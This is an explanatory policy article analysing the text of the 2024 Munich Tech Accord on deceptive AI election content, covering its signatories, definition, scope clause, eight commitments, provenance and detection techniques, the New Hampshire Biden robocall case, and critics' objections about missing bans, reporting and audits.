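# The 2024 Munich Tech Accord on deceptive AI in elections: what its text pledged and what it left out

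## What is the accord, and what does it cover?

*A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) is a voluntary agreement in which technology companies promised to work against AI-made fakes that mislead voters. It is also called the AI Elections Accord or the Munich Tech Accord. Twenty companies announced it on 16 February 2024 at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on security policy. More than four billion people in over 40 countries could vote that year. The text is about 1,600 words long and consists of a preamble, one definition, seven goals and eight commitments that applied "through 2024".

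The push for the accord began late in 2023. In Microsoft's *Meeting the moment* (2024), published on launch day, the company's president, Brad Smith, recalled that everyone seemed to want something done about deepfakes (realistic AI-made imitations of real people), but too few were doing enough, especially together. Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Adobe and TikTok developed the text, according to a Washington Post story that Stars and Stripes (2024) carried three days before the launch. Much of it resembled a voluntary pledge that several AI companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, had made at the White House in July 2023 to try to identify and label AI content. The accord added promises to educate users and to be open about the companies' own work on deepfakes.

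X, formerly Twitter, had not signed when the Post obtained its copy, but it had by the Friday. The Associated Press article *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (O'Brien and Swenson, 2024) counted its signing among the day's biggest surprises, since Elon Musk had sharply cut the company's moderation teams after buying it. Midjourney, which runs a popular image generator, did not sign.

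### Who signed

The accord grew from 20 signatories to 27. The launch release, *Technology Industry to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), lists 20 "as of today". *Senate Intel Chairman Pushes Companies to Follow Through On Commitments* (2024), from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, shows that Warner, who then chaired the US Senate Intelligence Committee, had written to 26 by 14 May. The 27th is Zefr, whose web page about the agreement, *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), is labelled October 2024, so it probably joined between May and October. The conference's undated list, *Signatories of the AI Elections Accord*, includes all 27.

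Some later accounts wrongly give that total as the number of signatories at the launch. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, wrote in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) that 27 companies had signed a year earlier. Its earlier commentary, Brennan Center (2024), gave the correct figure of 20.

| Main business | Signed at the launch | Joined later |
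|---|---|---|
| AI model developers | Adobe, Amazon, Anthropic, ElevenLabs, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Microsoft, OpenAI, Stability AI | LG AI Research |
| Social platforms | LinkedIn, Meta, Snap, TikTok, X | |
| Security and media-checking firms | McAfee, Trend Micro, Truepic | Gen, TrueMedia, Zefr |
| Chip and software makers | Arm, Nota | GitHub, Intuit, NetApp |

The rows are approximate because some companies fit in more than one. Google also runs YouTube, and Meta develops AI models as well as running Facebook and Instagram. Microsoft owns LinkedIn and GitHub, so the 27 names represent 25 separate owners.

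Smith described deepfakes as a problem that connects the companies whose tools can make them with the companies whose services can spread them. Several signatories fit neither group. Arm, for example, designs processors and has no feed to moderate. The launch release applies the commitments only "where they are relevant for services each company provides", and when the Brennan Center later graded the signatories, it marked Arm "not applicable" on the commitments about content. The count of 27 signatories therefore overstates how many companies took on any given promise.

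### The techniques the text relies on

Three techniques recur in the accord: signed metadata, watermarks and classifiers. Signed metadata is a record that travels with a file. The accord's example is the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which users see as Content Credentials. The software that makes a picture records what made it, when, and whether AI was involved, adds a checksum computed from the picture's data, and signs the record cryptographically so that later tampering shows. But anyone can strip the record out, and the Brennan Center called C2PA marks "trivially easy to remove in seconds". A watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is embedded in the pixels or sound, usually as a pattern that people don't notice but a matching detector can find. It can survive a copy that drops the metadata, though editing may degrade it, and it is of little use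 to a platform without the detector. Both techniques need the cooperation of whoever built the generator. A classifier doesn't need that cooperation, because it estimates from the content alone whether AI made it. It can be wrong in either direction, however, and some classifiers recognise only their own maker's output. The public classifier that ElevenLabs describes in the signatories' *Progress Update* (2024) tests whether a clip came from an ElevenLabs tool, so a negative result doesn't rule out other voice generators.

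The companies disagreed on how far to trust these methods. Adobe considered detection technology ineffective in its current state and concentrated on provenance, according to notes by the Brennan Center (2025). In letters to technology companies two years after Munich, Warner (2026) still urged platforms to develop or buy classifiers for media that arrive without credentials or watermarks, since provenance cannot help in those cases.

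In the accord, the signatories recognised that "no individual solution or combination of solutions" can fully mitigate the risk, and they named metadata, watermarking and classifiers in the same sentence. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a Microsoft Research report, later modelled combinations of signed provenance, watermarks and fingerprints. (A fingerprint is a code computed from a file, which a checker can look up in a database of known files.) Of 60 combinations, 20 gave a high-confidence answer under realistic attacks, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably*. Those 20 all needed either a valid signed record that matched the content or a watermark that led to one. So the techniques work best on files whose makers wanted people to know where they came from, whereas propagandists want to hide the origin of theirs.

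At the accord's launch, efforts to label AI audio and video lagged behind those for images, OPB's *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (2024) noted, although audio had already been used in some of the best-known election fakes.

### The definition

Nearly every commitment in the accord depends on one defined term, Deceptive AI Election Content. The term covers "convincing" audio, video and images made with AI that "deceptively fake or alter the appearance, voice, or actions" of candidates, election officials and "other key stakeholders in a democratic election". It also covers such content when it gives voters false information about "when, where, and how they can lawfully vote". The rest of this section calls these two parts of the definition the impersonation limb and the voting-information limb.

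The accord covers only audio, video and images. The Brennan Center criticised the omission of written text within months, because people had already used chatbots to spread election misinformation. The content must also be at least partly AI-generated. Smith described a Russian operation that spliced fake audio into excerpts of real news video. If AI made the audio, the video would meet this requirement even though most of the footage was genuine.

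The accord covers only "convincing" fakes, which excludes crude fakes and obvious cartoons. The text gives no test for what counts as convincing, and it's unclear whether a fake must be able to fool a careful viewer or only someone scrolling past on a phone. The launch release omits the word from its paraphrase (along with "lawfully"), so someone who read only the release would think the companies had agreed to address a wider class of fakes than they had.

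Because of the word "deceptively", the accord does not cover synthetic media that fool nobody about what they are. Before Indonesia's 2024 election, a party leader shared a video that cloned the face and voice of Suharto, the country's dead dictator, with a notice that AI had made it. O'Brien and Swenson reported that critics objected, but a disclosed clone is hard to call deceptive. The speeches that Imran Khan made with AI from a Pakistani jail are probably not covered either, provided that listeners knew how he had made them.

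The accord is less clear about whether the person making a fake must intend to deceive. Its preamble warns about the "intentional and undisclosed" making and spreading of deceptive AI content, but neither word is in the definition. In the *Progress Update*, Google described its target as "intentional, undisclosed, and deceptive" imagery, audio or video, which is narrower than the definition it had signed.

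The accord's impersonation provision covers candidates, election officials and "key stakeholders", a category whose limits the signatories didn't specify. It would presumably include a party leader who isn't a candidate, and perhaps a prominent journalist or election observer.

The half of the definition about voting information doesn't require impersonation, so an invented newsreader who announces the wrong closing time for the polls counts. This half also omits the word "deceptively", so on a literal reading it would include an honest mistake in a synthetic voice-over. But it covers only the mechanics of voting, such as dates, places and methods, not false claims about whether officials count the votes honestly or who won.

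### The scope clause

The accord does not cover everything that meets its definition of Deceptive AI Election Content. Under a separate clause, the signatories undertook to manage risks only from content that people create through the signatories' "publicly accessible, large-scale platforms or open foundational models" or distribute on the signatories' large social or publishing platforms. An open foundation model is a general-purpose model that others can download and run.

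The accord covers open models, so their developers can't excuse a fake by saying it was made on someone else's computer. Stability AI and Meta had both released such models, and the Brennan Center thought the pledges were especially unconvincing from those two companies because a developer that gives a model away can't see what people do with it.

The accord excludes models and demos for research, as well as models "primarily" for business customers. The signatories say these present different risks and different opportunities to reduce harm. That is a fair reason to exclude a tool that only a company's own staff can use. It is less convincing for a model that a business buys and builds into a public product, and the word "primarily" leaves the developer plenty of room to decide which kind of model it has. The exclusion doesn't extend to platforms, so if someone makes a fake with an enterprise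 tool, or with Midjourney's, and posts it on TikTok, TikTok's commitments under the accord still apply.

Some signatories reported work that the clause did not require. LG AI Research cited ChatEXAONE, a text assistant launched for LG Group employees, as evidence of progress. The accord does not cover ChatEXAONE, both because it is an enterprise tool and because it generates text. OpenAI listed provenance measures for its video model, Sora, and its voice model, Voice Engine, while both were still small research previews.

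Everything else is subject to a final qualifier, that the signatories manage these risks "in line with their own policies and practices". The definition therefore identifies a shared concern but leaves each company to decide what to do about it. The accord doesn't ban fakes or set a common rule for handling them. At the time, TikTok prohibited AI fakes of public figures in political endorsements, while Meta required political advertisers to disclose their use of AI. Both could sign without changing those rules. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told the Associated Press that the accord was not an attempt to "impose a straitjacket on everybody". This flexibility helps explain how such different companies could agree to the same text.

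### Four cases at the boundary

**The accord covers AI clones of a candidate's voice.** Shortly before Slovakia's 2023 election, AI-made recordings imitated a liberal candidate discussing plans to rig the vote and raise the price of beer, and they spread widely on social media as real. Convincing audio of a candidate on a large platform is the accord's central case. If a clone reaches voters by telephone, as the fake Biden call did before the New Hampshire primary, the accord covers it only if a signatory's public tool or open model produced it, because a phone line isn't a social or publishing platform.

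**A chatbot's written answer giving the wrong polling date falls outside the accord.** The accord covers false information about when, where and how to vote, but not when it comes as text. If the same chatbot spoke its answer in a realistic voice, that provision would arguably apply. *Chatbots spread false information* (Tisler and Clapman, 2024) discussed chatbot answers that falsely told X users Kamala Harris could no longer head the Democratic ticket. The provision wouldn't cover that claim even as audio, because it concerns who can stand. Chatbots have since improved considerably on voters' questions. The States United Democracy Center found that verifiable factual errors fell from 8.2% to 0% for ChatGPT between autumn 2025 and winter 2026, and from 6.9% to 0% for Google's AI. Results on a broader set of questions look much worse. Forum AI's researchers found at least one factual error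 in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

**The accord does not cover hand-edited videos.** Slowing down a candidate's speech or cutting out half a sentence with ordinary software makes a cheapfake, which contains nothing generated by AI. The signatories acknowledged in the preamble that cheapfakes "can be used for similar purposes", but left them to each company's existing rules. This is a large gap in practice. In August 2024, Microsoft's threat analysts reported that many of the actors they tracked had gone back to simple digital manipulation and other older methods (quoted in Atlantic Council, 2024).

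**An AI image of anonymous people destroying ballots arguably falls outside both parts of the accord's definition**, though a signatory could read the text differently. The image gives no false date, place or method of voting. It also imitates nobody in particular, and it's hard to see how one can "fake or alter the appearance" of a person who doesn't exist. The best counterargument is that figures with poll workers' badges are fake election officials, and that the definition doesn't require a named official. If that argument fails, the accord doesn't cover a common kind of election lie. Lawrence Norden told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that he and other Brennan Center testers had asked AI tools in 2026 for images supporting familiar fraud myths, and that every tool produced some. He added that the tools sometimes included unrequested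 government seals and real officials. An image showing a recognisable official would fall under the impersonation part of the definition.

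## What did the signatories promise to do?

Of the accord's seven goals and eight commitments, only the commitments are promises to act. The signatories listed the goals as aims to advance, and then wrote that, in pursuit of them, "we commit to the following steps". In the text that the Munich Security Conference published, the goals are:

1. Prevention: researching, investing in "and/or" deploying reasonable precautions to limit the risk of people generating deliberately deceptive election content.
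2. Provenance: attaching signals that identify where content came from, where appropriate and technically feasible.
3. Detection: attempting to detect deceptive content or authenticated content, for example by reading provenance signals across platforms.
4. Responsive protection: responding swiftly and proportionately when people make and spread such content.
5. Evaluation: working together to evaluate how the companies dealt with such content and to learn from it.
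6. Public awareness: joining in efforts to teach people media literacy and how to avoid being fooled.
7. Resilience: supporting defensive tools and resources, such as AI literacy programmes and open-source software.

### The eight commitments

The table gives the operative words of each commitment, the least a company could do to satisfy it on a literal reading, and the actions the signatories listed only as examples. The minimums are an interpretation because the accord sets no thresholds.

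| Commitment | Operative words | Minimum | Examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a. Identifying or certifying content | "Supporting the development" | Back some work on identifying AI images or certifying where content came from | Classifiers, watermarks, signed metadata |
| 1b. Provenance research | "Continuing to invest" | Keep investing in new provenance technology | None |
| 1c. Marking AI output | "Working toward attaching" | Make some progress towards machine-readable marks on realistic output from models in scope | None |
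| 2. Assessing models | "Assessing" | Examine models in scope for election risks | None |
| 3. Detecting content | "Seeking to detect" | Make a real attempt to find such content on its own platforms | Detection technology, reading other companies' provenance signals, moderation services, disclosure by creators, public reporting |
| 4. Addressing content | "Seeking to appropriately address" | Make a real attempt to deal with what it finds | Publishing policies, labelling realistic AI content |
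| 5. Sharing across companies | "sharing best practices and exploring pathways" | Share some practices and look into ways to share tools or signals | None |
| 6. Transparency | "Providing transparency to the public" | Tell the public something about how it deals with such content | Publishing policies, research updates, news of other actions |
| 7. Outside experts | "Continuing to engage" | Keep talking to civil society groups and academics | None |
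| 8. Public awareness | "Supporting efforts" | Back some effort to inform or protect the public | Education campaigns, tools that give context, open-source tools, help for other organisations |

The last column uses a distinction from the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the appendix to its grades for the signatories. The graders treated phrases such as "by sharing best practices" as binding and phrases such as "this might include" as non-binding, and they scrutinized binding language more closely. "Binding" refers only to the wording, because the whole accord is voluntary.

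A company that did nothing would clearly break the promises to assess its models, share best practices and inform the public. The wording of other commitments is easier to satisfy. A company that already funded provenance research and met with academics could keep commitments 1b and 7 without changing anything. A company that promised to be "working toward" marking its output could keep that promise without having marked any of it by the end of 2024.

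Commitment 1 is the hardest to interpret. It opens with "Developing and implementing technology", followed by "by" and three sub-parts, none of which requires a finished product. Because the sub-parts explain how the signatories meant to carry out the opening promise, it seems more natural to read the commitment as not requiring them to put any technology into use. The word "implementing" could support a stricter reading, since a company that studied watermarks all year without using one arguably hadn't implemented anything.

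Commitment 1a refers to identifying realistic AI-generated "images", while 1b and 1c list audio, video and images. This may be a drafting slip, but taken literally, it means that no signatory promised under 1a to support the detection of cloned voices. A voice company could still satisfy 1a through its other half, which covers certifying the authenticity and origin of "content" of any kind.

In Commitment 2, the signatories promised little beyond assessing their models to understand how people might abuse them, "in furtherance of improving our controls". They didn't promise to make the improvements, publish the assessments or hold back a risky model. Smith wrote in his launch-day post for Microsoft that the first two commitments call on companies to strengthen their controls, with measures such as blocking abusive prompts and rapidly banning abusive users, but the accord mentions neither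 measure.

In Commitment 5, companies promised to share best practices, which might mean a presentation at an industry meeting. They promised only to explore ways of sharing technical signals, such as a fingerprint that would let one platform find copies of a fake another had already caught. Smith went further, saying his own company would share information about the deepfakes it detected. Warner (2024), who called the commitments "high-level" but a clear roadmap, asked the signatories three months after Munich whether they would join a common database of content that broke their rules.

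Most summaries make the promises sound firmer than they are. In its launch release, the Munich Security Conference (2024) shortened commitment 5 to "Fostering cross-industry resilience", and the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) used the same phrase. Neither mentions that the companies agreed only to explore sharing their tools. The Brennan Center's 2025 brief summarized commitment 4 as "Respond effectively", including by enforcing policies to limit the spread of disinformation, but the accord does not mention effectiveness.

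The Brennan Center also graded companies against a higher standard than the accord's text literally required. It generally gave full marks only to companies that reported most of the example actions. Google, for instance, wrote in the signatories' progress update that it supported media literacy efforts, but received "partially met" on public awareness because it named no specific actions. Commitment 8 requires signatories to support such efforts, so the grade reflects how much Google reported and doesn't establish a breach. For commitment 4, the Brennan Center's scoring sheet lists "Removal and consequences", but the signatories had mentioned neither.

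### Where the goals are stronger than the commitments

Several of the accord's commitments are weaker than the corresponding goals, most clearly on provenance. The goal is "attaching" provenance signals where appropriate and technically feasible, but in commitment 1c the signatories commit only to "working toward attaching" machine-readable information, "as appropriate", to realistic content from models in scope. They had some reason for caution, because labelling of audio and video lagged. But the goal already allowed for technical limits, so adding "working toward" mainly protects a company that could have attached signals but hadn't yet. When Warner wrote to companies again in March 2026, he urged them simply to "attach" robust credentials to any media made with their products.

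Commitment 4 weakens the goal on responses even more. It replaces "swift and proportionate responses" with "seeking to appropriately address", which drops any mention of speed and substitutes the company's own view of what is appropriate for proportionality. The goal also covers incidents in which fakes are created or spread, whereas commitment 4 covers only content on a distribution platform. As a result, no commitment requires the maker of an AI tool to act against a customer who used it to make a fake.

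The prevention goal is weak because its "and/or" lets a company pursue it through research alone, without deploying any precautions. The goal also covers only "deliberately" deceptive content, though the word "deliberately" isn't in the accord's definition. Commitment 2 is a little firmer, since a company has to assess its own models and can't rely on research in general.

None of the accord's commitments specifically covers its goal of collective evaluation. The closest is the commitment to share best practices, during which companies might well discuss what had worked. But companies can describe their methods to each other without evaluating the results, and no signatory promised a joint review after the elections.

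Some commitments are worded about as strongly as the goals. The goal of "attempting to detect" and the commitment to "seeking to detect" are about equally strong, although the commitment covers less content. Commitment 8 combines the goals on public awareness and resilience in much the same language. Two commitments, on transparency and on engaging outside experts, have no matching goal; the signatories had only acknowledged the importance of both in the preamble. The commitments are therefore broader than the goals in some places, but weaker on provenance and response, which would probably matter most to a voter looking at a fake.

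News coverage blurred the accord's list of goals with its list of steps. O'Brien and Swenson reported at the launch that companies had agreed to adopt "reasonable precautions" and would provide "swift and proportionate responses". Both phrases come from the goals. The companies signed the whole document, though, so a critic could hold them to its goals as well as its steps. The same article quoted Rachel Orey of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, who found the language not quite as strong as one might have expected but thought the companies deserved some credit and had their own interest in preventing misuse.

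### Limits on detection and response

Commitments 3 and 4 apply only to content on a signatory's own "online distribution platforms", so they require nothing of a company that makes a voice generator but runs no such platform, even if its customers' fakes spread widely on other companies' platforms. The Brennan Center nevertheless rated ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, as having met both, citing its classifier, monitoring and usage rules. The Center read the commitments generously, or perhaps judged the company more by the accord's goals than by its wording.

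The content must also be "intended for public distribution". This seems to exclude fakes shared in private messages, including on services that signatories own, such as Meta's WhatsApp. It's less clear whether it excludes fakes shared in a closed group of several thousand members. Commitment 3 adds the condition that viewers could mistake the content for real, which largely repeats the definition's requirement that a fake be convincing.

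Commitment 4 is narrower still because it covers only content "we detect", so a platform that searches less will have less to address. Reports from the public reduce this problem on platforms that accept them, but accepting them is optional. It is one of the examples under commitment 3, and the "and/or" in that list lets a company choose among them.

The accord lists only two responses for a platform that finds a fake: publishing its policies and giving viewers context. A platform could therefore label a faked speech and leave it up. Smith promised more for Microsoft, which would "remove and ban" such content from LinkedIn and its gaming network and set up an appeals process for users. Clegg defended the looser approach, telling the Associated Press that nobody in the industry thought companies could handle the technology by "trying to play whack-a-mole" with everything that might mislead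 someone.

A free-expression clause follows commitment 4. When platforms consider what to do, they "will pay attention to context", and particularly to protecting "educational, documentary, artistic, satirical, and political expression". The clause does not include the words "seeking to", so the signatories stated their duty of restraint more directly than their duty to act. But the clause does not exempt satire, so a platform could consider the context and still remove a parody.

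The clause matters most when content meets the definition but also has some value. A documentary might replay a fake speech to explain how it fooled people, or a comedian's clone might be convincing enough that some viewers miss the joke. "Political expression" is the item on the list that is hard to apply, because almost anything that imitates a candidate is political. If a campaign publishes an attack advert with an opponent's cloned voice, a platform could cite commitment 4 to remove it or the clause to leave it up, and the signatories gave no rule for choosing. The clause applies only to platform operators, so a company that makes an image generator is free to refuse every request for political satire.

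### One fake, eight commitments: the New Hampshire robocall

The best-known American election fake of that winter shows how the commitments fit together. The Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, set out the facts in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024). On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It urged them to "save your vote for the November election", although voting in the primary would not have stopped anyone from voting then. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had written the script and included "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's. An acquaintance produced the audio for $150 with software on ElevenLabs' website. Voice Broadcasting, a calling company, then placed 9,581 calls over the equipment of a sister company, Life Corp., using the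 caller ID of a prominent local Democrat's household. Lingo Telecom put some of the calls onto the phone network.

The call came almost four weeks before the accord, so no signatory broke a promise over it. The same call in March would have come after the signatories had made their promises.

The Biden robocall would fit the accord's definition. It used a convincing clone of his voice, and faking a "voice" is enough without naming the speaker. In *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024), the New Hampshire Department of Justice announced Kramer's indictment under state law for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. A jury acquitted him of every charge in June 2025, as Ramer (2025) reported in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*. His lawyers had argued that the message never gave Biden's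 name and that Biden wasn't a declared candidate in the primary, which he won through write-in votes. But the accord also covers "other key stakeholders", which surely include a sitting president.

Commitments 1 and 2 would apply to ElevenLabs, which signed the accord and whose tool was open to the public. Commitment 1 would require it to work toward marking the audio its users generated. Signed metadata wouldn't have helped the voters, because a phone call transmits only the sound, not the file containing the metadata. A watermark in the sound might have helped investigators, if it survived the phone line. Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024) reports that an analysis by Pindrop, a company that detects voice fraud, connected the recording to ElevenLabs.

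Under commitment 2, ElevenLabs would have to examine how people could use its voice cloning to mislead voters. In its plans for the 2024 elections, the company described a "no-go voices" safeguard to stop users from imitating candidates for president or prime minister, starting with those in the US and the UK. Commitment 2 doesn't require a block like that, which might have prevented the recording.

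Commitments 3 and 4 would not cover the call because they apply only to online platforms. Voice Broadcasting, Life Corp. and Lingo are also not on the Munich Security Conference's list of signatories. If someone later uploaded a recording to YouTube or X, both commitments would apply to that copy. But many such uploads would be news reports about the fake, and the free-expression clause would be a reason to leave those up.

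After the real call, ElevenLabs traced the audio to its creator and suspended the account, an unnamed source told reporters. The fourth goal describes this sort of response to the creation of a fake, but no commitment would have required it. Public authorities imposed the heavier penalties. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for the false caller ID rather than the cloned voice, and he told the Associated Press that he wouldn't pay. In a separate suit by the League of Women Voters, a US civic group, a federal court entered a default judgment against him and permanently barred him from sending deceptive AI-generated political robocalls.

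The remaining commitments would apply only loosely. Under commitment 5, ElevenLabs would have to share best practices and explore ways to pass on technical signals after such an incident. The wording allows signatories to share with outsiders, such as the phone companies that could have used those signals most, but doesn't clearly require it. A published policy would satisfy commitment 6, and ElevenLabs already had public terms that banned robocalls impersonating other people. It wouldn't have to tell the public what it had done about this call.

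Commitment 7 would require a company to keep talking with outside experts, whether or not they discussed a particular cloned-voice call. A campaign warning voters that a familiar voice on the phone might be a clone would count towards commitment 8, but so would support for a general media literacy course.

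## What did the text leave out, and does it matter?

The accord contains no ban on deceptive election content, no duty to remove it, no required reports, no audit and no penalty, and its commitments expired after ten and a half months. These gaps are separate from its limits on scope, such as the exclusion of text and enterprise models. Critics raised most of the gaps on launch day or within a few months. The companies and their defenders had a reasonable answer about the missing ban and a partial one about the missing penalties, but little to say about the missing reports. That omission probably mattered most, because without reports outsiders couldn't tell whether the rest of the accord was working.

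### No ban and no duty to remove

O'Brien and Swenson reported on launch day that the companies weren't committing to ban or remove deepfakes, and the NPR story that OPB carried also said they weren't committing to a ban. The Brennan Center (2024) nevertheless described the pledges as including commitments to "remove deceptive content when needed", although a platform can satisfy commitment 4 with a label.

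One defence of leaving out a removal duty is that it would have caught satire and ordinary political speech. Clegg said each company "quite rightly" had its own content policies, and a common rule would have forced them all to draw the line between parody and deception in the same place. NPR's less flattering explanation, which is compatible with this defence, is that the industry was reluctant to police political content after critics on the right had campaigned against platforms in Congress and the courts.

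The other defence is that loose wording brought in more companies, and X is the obvious example. Its chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, said X would work with its peers against AI threats "while also protecting free speech", and it's hard to imagine the company signing an accord that required it to delete deceptive content. Without X, the accord would have missed a large platform where misinformation had surged, according to researchers NPR cited.

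These arguments are fairly persuasive for fakes of politicians, but much less so for false voting information. A synthetic newsreader who gives the wrong polling date has little value as satire, and Meta already removed false claims about the dates, places and methods of voting, whether or not AI had made them. The signatories could have promised to remove only false voting information and left the rest to each company, or promised removal with an exception for satire. Smith, writing for Microsoft, didn't believe free expression should protect anything the accord covered.

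Deferring to each company's rules also assumes that the companies enforce them. Just Security's *Tracking Tech Company Commitments to Combat the Misuse of AI in Elections* noted that the policies didn't specify how they would be enforced, whether by detection software or by staff.

### No deadlines, metrics or required reports

For the Brennan Center, the accord's greatest weakness was that its promises were vague and voluntary, with no reporting mechanism and no benchmarks for outsiders to use. The Center wanted each company to publish a monthly report that included:

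- how much AI-generated content it had removed, how often it had blocked users from creating election content, and under which policies
- how many people worked full time on identifying AI material, and how much money the company spent on it
- the results of its risk assessments
- how many moderators and investigators it employed, and how many of them were fluent in the languages of countries holding elections

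Most of this requires no new technology. A company knows how many moderators it employs.

Figures would have been especially useful because, as NPR observed, the accord largely described work already under way. Meta, TikTok and Google already required users to disclose realistic AI content, and a week before Munich Meta had announced that it would label images from leading AI tools. The Brennan Center said that half the signatories had also joined the earlier White House pledge and had reported too little on it for anyone to judge them. A signatory could therefore list real activity at the end of 2024 without showing that the accord had caused any of it.

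The only date in the commitments is the end of 2024, when nearly all of that year's voters had already voted. The first round of India's election was over by the time the Office of Senator Mark Warner released his letter to the signatories in May. Nicole Gill, who runs the advocacy group Accountable Tech, said on launch day that people had needed labels on AI content "yesterday" (Accountable Tech, 2024).

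Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, gave the most direct reply to the criticisms in *Tech firms' promise to fight election fakes is a good start* (2024), calling them "valid, but also beside the point". It argued that nobody had a complete solution to election fakes, and that even a perfect one would have come too late for that year's elections. Signatories without existing staff and research on deepfakes would also struggle to build much in the time available.

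That is a good argument against common technical requirements, but it doesn't justify the lack of a reporting requirement. Bruegel more or less conceded this, since it expected even the least prepared companies to be open about their practices. The signatories published a joint progress update covering February to September 2024, and Microsoft separately promised an annual transparency report with data on how it applied its policies. But the accord required neither, and companies could choose what to include.

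Clegg's main argument for the accord was that no company, government or civil society organization could deal with the problem alone, because AI content moves quickly between platforms. He was surely right, and this explains why the companies wanted a joint text. It is also an argument for metrics, because if Meta's defences depend on what TikTok and OpenAI do, Meta has as much reason as any watchdog to want figures from them.

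### No audit, penalty or formal role for outsiders

The Brennan Center called the pledges "entirely unenforceable". Nora Benavidez of Free Press, a US media advocacy group, saw little reason to rely on the companies' goodwill. In the group's *Big Tech's Voluntary Accord* (2024), she said that technology companies commit to vague democratic standards every election cycle and then do not fully deliver on them.

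The text gives outside experts only a small role. Under commitment 7, companies engage with them "through established channels or events" to inform the companies' "independent development" of their own tools. A voting-rights group that finds a failure can raise it at a meeting, but the accord doesn't require the company to respond. Just Security's *The Munich Security Conference Provides an Opportunity to Improve* (2025) proposed formal channels such as safety advisory councils. One of its models was the advisory network of the Christchurch Call, a pledge by governments and technology companies to act against terrorist content online.

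Smith answered that protecting elections begins with governments. He wrote that the tech sector couldn't do it alone, and that it wouldn't be proper even if it could, because "no one elected any tech executive". He wanted governments to apply existing laws and develop new ones. In the Munich Security Conference's *The launch of the AI Elections Accord* (2024), Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, similarly promised to insist on full compliance with the law while supporting voluntary action.

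This is a fair reply about penalties, since it would be odd for companies like Google and TikTok to fine each other over election videos. It's weaker on audits, because companies can hire an independent auditor without waiting for a law. The reply also depends on legislators acting. In *Tech Accord Will Help Protect Elections from AI* (2024), Lisa Gilbert of Public Citizen, a US consumer advocacy group, welcomed the accord but wanted every signatory to support the deepfake bills then pending in Congress and the states. The accord included no such promise. Two years later, Warner still described the voluntary efforts, along with a patchwork of state laws, as "some of the only meaningful interventions" before the 2026 midterms.

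### The end date

The signatories justified a one-year effort by saying that the fakes were new and that 2024 was an "exceptional year" for elections. A fixed term probably also made the accord easier to sign. The term fit even the 2024 American election poorly, because the commitments lapsed six days before Congress counted the electoral votes on 6 January 2025. Germany voted the following month, and Just Security also pointed to elections due that year in Canada, Australia and Japan. It warned that companies' temporary election measures had missed critical parts of the process before, and wanted companies to make election work part of their normal operations.

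Bruegel's defence that the accord was a start only works if further action follows. In a June 2026 open letter, *A Call to Tech Companies* (Verified Voting, 2026), 24 civil society groups were still asking companies to commit or recommit to the accord for future elections. By October, senior Democrats were warning technology companies about "backsliding" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Democrats warn tech firms of election security 'backsliding' ahead of midterms*).

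### Staff, data and risky products

Free Press counted 17 policies that Meta, Twitter and YouTube had dropped in the year to November 2023. The three companies had also laid off more than 40,000 people, with significant cuts among moderators and trust-and-safety staff. Benavidez wanted people who understood the local language and context to review moderation decisions. In the accord's preamble, the signatories praised AI for helping teams work across many languages, but they didn't promise to hire people who speak them. Better software might let a smaller team catch more fakes, which would make headcount a poor measure. Checking that would take accuracy figures, which the accord didn't require either.

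Just Security also pointed out that X had made its data prohibitively expensive for researchers and that Meta had shut down CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking how posts spread. Meta closed it in August 2024, in the middle of the accord's term, without breaking any commitment. The 2024 arguments about free speech and flexibility don't justify leaving out researchers' access to data. Privacy might justify limits on data about individual users, but it would hardly rule out sharing totals.

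The most demanding request came from Public Citizen's Gilbert, who wanted AI companies to hold back technology that posed major election risks, "especially text-to-video", until they had adequate safeguards. OpenAI had unveiled Sora, its text-to-video model, the day before the accord. It didn't release Sora to the general public until December 2024, after the US election, but commitment 2 would have allowed a release at any time after OpenAI assessed the risks.

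Gilbert didn't define "adequate", and a company that waits alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. That risk is a reason to include restraint in a joint agreement, where competitors could all accept the same delay. Smith and Clegg's case for acting together therefore supports her request more than it weakens it.

Other critics thought the accord focused on the wrong product. Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist who co-founded the Integrity Institute, told the Associated Press it was a "positive step", but wanted platforms to build recommendation systems that don't put engagement above everything else. The accord has no commitment on how platforms rank or recommend posts.

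### What more specific wording looks like

Two documents show how the companies could have written firmer promises. The first is the Santa Clara Principles, content moderation standards that human rights groups and academics launched in 2018 and later expanded. Just Security judged the accord's transparency commitments weak by comparison. The second is Sen. Mark Warner's letter of 16 March 2026 to 17 companies, including some that had never signed the accord, such as Midjourney and Reddit (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media*, 2026).

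| Subject | The accord | More specific version |
|---|---|---|
| Public reporting | Provide transparency, "for instance" by publishing policies | Santa Clara Principles: publish the number of items acted on and accounts suspended, by country and rule; appeals and their results; accuracy rates of automated tools; ideally every quarter |
| Marking AI media | "Working toward attaching" machine-readable information, "as appropriate", to realistic output | Warner: attach content credentials and other relevant signals, including "prominent visible watermarks", to any media made with the product; require resellers to do the same |
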